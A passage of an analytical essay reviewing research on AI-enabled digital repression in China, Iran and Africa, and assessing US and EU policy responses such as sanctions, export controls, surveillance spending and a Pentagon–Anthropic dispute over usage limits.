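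Anastasopoulos and Lian concede that AI can identify known individuals in controlled settings, filter predictable content and sort leads for human investigators. Much of what the essay describes fits these uses, including censorship and the facial recognition gates in Xinjiang. Their objection is strongest against the essay's claim that analysts can search personal records for people who are likely to dissent but haven't yet acted.

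They expect mistakes to produce a backlash, but the evidence is mixed. According to an abstract in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu's later research used experiments, a national survey and the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin explosion, and found that digital surveillance suppresses political participation. Xu expects digital surveillance to spread without much resistance because people find it unintrusive. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that surveillance in China makes people more compliant in everyday life, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and reassess the risk of disobeying. If so, a regime can't rely indefinitely on people's fear of being watched.

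### Protest in China since 2022

During the pandemic, an automated health code on Chinese citizens' phones turned green, yellow or red and determined whether they could travel or even leave home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to a protest over frozen accounts. This effectively blocked a known group, but it also showed millions of people that the system could be abused.

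In November 2022, anger at the lockdowns led to protests in several Chinese cities, where people held up blank sheets of paper so that there was nothing to censor. On 7 December the government announced its broadest relaxation of the rules since the pandemic began, while police detained or pressured some participants. Anastasopoulos and Lian treat this as a failure of the surveillance state. It did fail to prevent protest, but the party's hold on power was never in obvious danger. The economy was also under strain, so the protesters may not deserve all the credit for the change of policy.

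Writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that the number of incidents in the China Dissent Monitor, a record of protests and other public dissent, has kept rising even as digital control has deepened. They argue that surveillance makes organising harder but doesn't resolve grievances such as unpaid wages and seized land, and that it may weaken the public trust on which stability depends.

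The trend is evidence against any claim that AI has ended protest in China, but it doesn't show that AI has no effect, because nobody knows how much dissent there would have been without it. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may well be suppressing some. A worsening economy could increase protest faster than surveillance reduces it, and part of the increase may come from better recording. *AI-tocracy* handles this problem better because it compares how different places respond to similar conditions, but its data on unrest end in 2020. Many of the incidents also concern unpaid wages, demolished homes or local corruption, which Beijing can often tolerate or blame on local officials.

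Carrozza and colleagues add that China's control depends on a dense network of neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police, which it built over decades. This makes China a poor guide to what AI can do alone. It is also somewhat at odds with their view that AI may most help aspiring autocrats in other countries, because buying a surveillance system does not give a government such a network.

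### Iran in 2026

Iran is the hardest recent case for the essay's argument. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI street cameras to identify women who broke the compulsory dress code. Many women kept defying the code. In January 2026, according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, millions of people protested across all 31 provinces, in the largest demonstrations since the 1979 revolution. The regime suppressed the protests with live ammunition and foreign militias. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll "may have exceeded thirty thousand", though the number is disputed.

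The uprising weakens the essay's claim that digital tools keep crowds from forming, and it weakens even more the suggestion that these tools can make physical repression unnecessary. It is more consistent with the working paper's finding on violence. Gohdes found something similar in Iran, where the internet shutdown of November 2019 accompanied mass repression and partly served to hide the security forces' actions.

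The regime survived, which fits the essay's argument, but Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute this to the killing and not to the technology. Its survival is therefore poor evidence that digital repression makes dictatorships durable. The uprising also doesn't show that surveillance was useless. Dragu and Lupu warn that studying only movements that mobilised will underestimate preventive repression, because groups the police broke up early never appear in the record. Iran had also installed these cameras to enforce a dress code, so their failure to stop the uprising is weaker evidence about systems designed to find the organisers of an uprising.

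## What the work asks of governments, and what they have done

Frantz and her co-authors want democracies to stop supplying dictators with repressive technology and to strengthen the laws that govern its use. Their research on which states use digital repression gives more support for strengthening the laws than for stopping the supply.

### Which states use digital repression

Frantz and Kendall-Taylor addressed this question in their 2023 chapter for the e-book that Ogden and Hagen edited. They considered regime type, digital capacity and wealth, and drew partly on a literature review they wrote in 2021 for USAID, then the US government's foreign aid agency.

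Regime type is one of the strongest predictors of use. The heaviest users in 2019 were North Korea, Turkmenistan, Eritrea and China, and use declines as countries become more democratic. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor reason that autocrats face fewer constraints and less risk of a public backlash. Part of the relationship is probably true by definition, since censorship lowers a country's score on most measures of democracy. There are also large exceptions, such as India, which has competitive elections but carried out 109 of the world's 155 internet shutdowns in 2020, according to figures that Ogden and Hagen cite in their introduction.

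Capacity is a much poorer guide. Many governments are good at cyber security but choose not to spy on their opponents. A government with little technical skill can still shut down the internet or buy surveillance software abroad. On average, autocracies use more digital repression than their capacity would suggest, and democracies use less.

Richer democracies use less digital repression than poorer ones, perhaps because they tend to have stronger institutions to hold officials to account. Richer dictatorships have more digital capacity than poorer ones but use digital repression about as much.

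If these patterns hold, a government's access to the tools matters less than whether anyone can stop it from misusing them. Steven Feldstein, who compiled the index of digital repression described earlier, makes a similar argument in his chapter of the e-book. He thinks policymakers focus too much on who supplies the technology and too little on why governments want it. In Brazil, for instance, blocking websites would provoke a backlash because of the country's tradition of free expression, so politicians have used disinformation instead.

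Frantz and Kendall-Taylor likewise conclude that courts, the legal system and civil society are the main protection. But they say researchers still need to find out which laws would work, so their most promising remedy remains rather vague.

### Dual use and fragile democracies

Much surveillance technology is dual use, meaning that it has both legitimate and repressive purposes. A government can use the same camera network to find stolen cars and to follow an opposition candidate. Frantz and Kendall-Taylor cite the political scientist Sheena Chestnut Greitens, who found that high crime rates help explain which countries adopt Chinese surveillance systems. A fragile democracy may therefore buy such a system to fight crime but have few means of preventing a later government from using it against political opponents.

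Established democracies can have this problem too. Greece's intelligence service monitored the financial journalist Thanasis Koukakis in 2020, and also authorised a wiretap of Nikos Androulakis, the leader of an opposition party. Two senior officials resigned in 2022 after the press reported on the surveillance. The prime minister denied later reports that the state had approved spyware attacks on more than thirty people. A weaker democracy might not have journalists who could expose such surveillance, as Greece did, or an inquiry like the European Parliament's to examine it.

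The evidence that digital tools cause democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of democracy by an elected government, is thin. In the essay, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues write that their research has linked the tools to a higher risk of backsliding in fragile democracies, but they give no figures and cite no study. Their working paper doesn't provide that evidence either, because it focuses on dictatorships. By 2023 Frantz and Kendall-Taylor had softened the claim, writing that less was known about democracies and that digital repression "may be facilitating backsliding" in fragile ones.

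The essay cites figures from Freedom House, a US organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties. Between 2013 and 2018, seven countries fell from "free" to "partly free", among them Hungary, Serbia and Indonesia, while three moved the other way. The authors don't show that digital tools played a part in any of the seven. Even if they had shown a link, buying surveillance equipment could be a symptom of democratic backsliding rather than a cause, because an elected leader who is already weakening the courts has an obvious reason to buy it. Frantz's later work on backsliding mostly blames leaders who personally control their parties.

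### The proposals

The essay ends with recommendations, nearly all for the United States:

- restrict exports of hardware that uses AI to identify people by face, voice or gait
- impose more sanctions on businesses that supply surveillance technology or training to abusive authoritarian regimes
- consider a law against American investment in companies that build AI for repression, such as the Chinese firm SenseTime
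- use the Global Magnitsky Act, which lets the US Treasury sanction foreigners involved in human rights abuses, against those responsible for AI-powered abuses
- help fragile democracies strengthen their laws on surveillance and their watchdog organisations
- lead in AI, set a good example at home and agree on a standard for digital surveillance with other democracies

The first three recommendations come from *The American AI Century* (2019), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where Kendall-Taylor worked. The report also recommends Magnitsky sanctions.

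The authors' statistics do not test whether any policy reduces repression, so none of the proposals follows from them. Most of the proposals do not depend on the weak estimate for regime survival either. If dictators who step up digital repression also torture and kill more people, a democracy has good reason to stop its companies from helping, whether or not that help keeps the regime in power longer.

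### What the United States did

The US government acted most readily on sanctions, and had started before the essay came out. In October 2019, as CNAS notes, the Trump administration restricted American exports to eight Chinese technology companies by putting them on the Entity List for their role in Xinjiang. SenseTime was one of the eight. The essay named officials responsible for Xinjiang as "clear candidates" for sanctions. Five months later, in July 2020, the Treasury used the Global Magnitsky Act against Xinjiang's police bureau and four current or former officials, including Chen Quanguo, the region's Communist Party secretary.

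The US Treasury then restricted investment. In December 2021 it barred Americans from buying SenseTime's shares. The company postponed its stock market listing in Hong Kong, excluded American investors and still raised more than $700 million that month. Broader Treasury rules, which took effect in January 2025, prohibit certain American investments in Chinese companies whose AI is intended for mass surveillance.

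Export law changed less. CNAS had wanted Congress to update a 1990 law, passed after the Tiananmen massacre, that restricts sales of police equipment to China. An Associated Press investigation, which appears in Broadband Breakfast's *U.S. Government Helped U.S. Firms Sell Tech Used for Surveillance in China*, found that Congress had repeatedly left gaps that let China get around the Tiananmen sanctions and other rules through cloud services and resellers. It also found that five administrations, Republican and Democratic, had allowed and even helped American companies to supply China's police, state bodies and surveillance industry.

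In July 2024, the Commerce Department's export control office, BIS, proposed two new controls on facial recognition (BIS, 2024), the nearest match to the essay's first proposal. One would cover systems specially designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, according to Kelley Drye's *BIS Proposes New Rule on Facial Recognition Systems* (2024). In the same announcement, BIS proposed tighter limits on American support for foreign police and security services, including those known to violate human rights. The facial recognition proposal does not appear to have become a final rule.

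The second Trump administration has emphasized selling American AI more than restricting it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for exporting the "full AI technology stack", from hardware to applications, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance (quoted in Miller & Chevalier, 2026). The plan would also tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. It serves the essay's aim of American leadership in AI, but a government's willingness to join an alliance is a poor predictor of how it will treat its critics.

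The proposal to help fragile democracies fits the authors' findings best, and USAID was its most obvious sponsor. 3ie (2023), an organisation that reviews evidence on development, described a new USAID "digital democracy" approach meant to help partner countries resist digital repression. But the Trump administration ended USAID's foreign aid work on 1 July 2025 and moved the remaining programmes to the State Department.

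### The market in Africa

Demand for surveillance systems has meanwhile grown. In March 2026 the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre, and the African Digital Rights Network published a study of "smart city" surveillance in 11 African countries. According to Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa* (2026), the governments spent at least $2 billion on facial recognition and systems that track cars. Nigeria spent over $470 million, Mauritius $456 million and Kenya $219 million. The true total is certainly higher, because the researchers found no figures for two countries and only incomplete accounts for the other nine.

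*African nations spending $1bn a year on harmful surveillance of citizens* (2023), an earlier study by the Institute of Development Studies, gives a higher rate of spending. It covers Nigeria, Ghana, Morocco, Malawi and Zambia. Its total isn't comparable with the later one because it is an annual figure for many kinds of digital surveillance, while the later total is cumulative and limited to public spaces.

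The 2026 study supports the authors' concern about dual use. Governments bought the systems to fight crime and terrorism, but the researchers found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced either. In Mozambique, officials put smart cameras in places where the political opposition is concentrated. The researchers also told the South China Morning Post that governments frequently repurposed the systems to monitor and repress opponents. The evidence is weaker for some other countries. In Zimbabwe, for example, Inter Press Service reports that government critics fear facial recognition is being used to target them, but this is not a documented case.

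Mauritius is a useful test of whether these purchases lead to autocracy. With only about 1.3 million people, it spent roughly $350 a person, compared with about $2 in Nigeria. In November 2024, days before an election and during a scandal over leaked phone taps, its government ordered a block on social media, then withdrew it after an outcry. The opposition won 60 of the 62 constituency seats. Ruling parties also lost elections in Zambia in 2021 and Senegal in 2024, both of which are in the study. Surveillance may still have harmed journalists and activists in these countries, but it did not keep their governments in power. This fits the authors' finding that institutions matter more than technical capacity, and it counts against PRIO's view that AI may help aspiring autocrats most.

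### Can export limits work?

An American ban would remove only one group of sellers. Chinese companies supply and finance most of the smart city systems in the 11 countries, and firms from South Korea, Israel and the United States sell there too. Feldstein points out that European, Israeli and American companies sell far more spyware than Chinese ones. Ogden and Hagen report that every EU member state has bought commercial spyware, and that the Israeli company NSO Group sold to 14 of them.

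Low prices make Chinese systems an easier substitute for American ones. Officials told Feldstein that low cost was the most compelling reason to buy from Chinese companies, and DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023) also emphasises affordability and availability. An American export ban will have little effect on a government that chose a Chinese system because it was cheap.

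Software is even harder to control. Feldstein argues that it is nearly impossible to stop general-purpose technology from spreading once companies have commercialised it. His argument has become stronger since, because anyone can now download and adapt capable AI models. A police force would still need cameras, databases and people to run the system, but it would no longer need a foreign company's permission to use the model.

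Cooperation between exporters could help, but the main agreement so far is weak. In March 2023 the United States and more than 20 other governments endorsed a code of conduct on using export controls to protect human rights. The code is voluntary, and neither China nor Israel endorsed it.

Export controls are more likely to work where there are few suppliers. CNAS calculated in 2019 that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had 90 percent of the market for the machines that make computer chips, and recommended joint limits on sales to China. It mainly wanted to protect America's technological lead, but such limits could also slow the production of chips for surveillance. Even with limits in place, China bought $20.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from American companies in 2024, the Associated Press found.

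Export limits can also have the more modest purpose of keeping a country from taking part in abuse, which is reasonable even if someone else will. The essay calls for laws to ensure that American companies are "not enabling human rights abuses". According to an Associated Press investigation published by Fortune (2025), American companies to a large degree designed and built China's surveillance state, and their technology helped the authorities track and grade almost the entire Uighur population of Xinjiang. Earlier restrictions might have made that system slower or more expensive to build, but new ones would do less because Chinese companies now make and export the equipment themselves.

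### Setting an example at home

The essay's most ambitious proposal is that democracies should agree on how they use surveillance, with the United States as the model. The European Union has since gone further than the United States in limiting surveillance by law. Its AI Act, whose first bans took effect in February 2025, prohibits social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. It also bars police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searching for missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and finding suspects in serious crimes.

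The law exempts systems used only for national security, so it would offer little protection against an intelligence service that monitors journalists. It regulates AI in the European market and does not stop a European company from selling a prohibited system to a dictatorship.

In the United States, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has raised the question of who sets limits on the government's use of AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes the litigation. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional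 retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

A military has reason to worry about depending on a supplier that can change how its tools behave, and refusing a restriction in a contract doesn't prove that the government plans to spy on its citizens. But punishing a company that asked for a limit on domestic surveillance makes it harder for the United States to present itself as a model of restraint. A limit in a contract would cover only one supplier's tools, and the Pentagon could buy from another. Legislation could bind the government whichever company it used, and would be closer to the legal safeguards the essay recommends for fragile democracies.
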